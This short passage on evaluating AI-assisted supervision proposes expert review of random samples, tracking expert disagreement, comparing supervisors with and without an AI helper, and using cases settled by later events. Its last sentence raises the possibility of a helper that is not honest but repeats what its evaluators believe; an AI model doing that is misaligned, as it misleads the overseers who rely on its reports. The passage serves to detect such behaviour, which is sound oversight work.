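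Independent experts with plenty of time could measure accuracy by reviewing a random sample of the supervisors' answers. They should also review cases in which the system didn't ask, and record where they disagree with each other, since an unsettled question shouldn't count as a wrong answer. Supervisors could handle half of the cases with an AI helper and half without. The most informative cases would be those that nobody could judge at the time but that later events settled, such as whether a new material lasted ten years, because they are the only ones that could show whether a helper is honest or just repeats what its evaluators believe.
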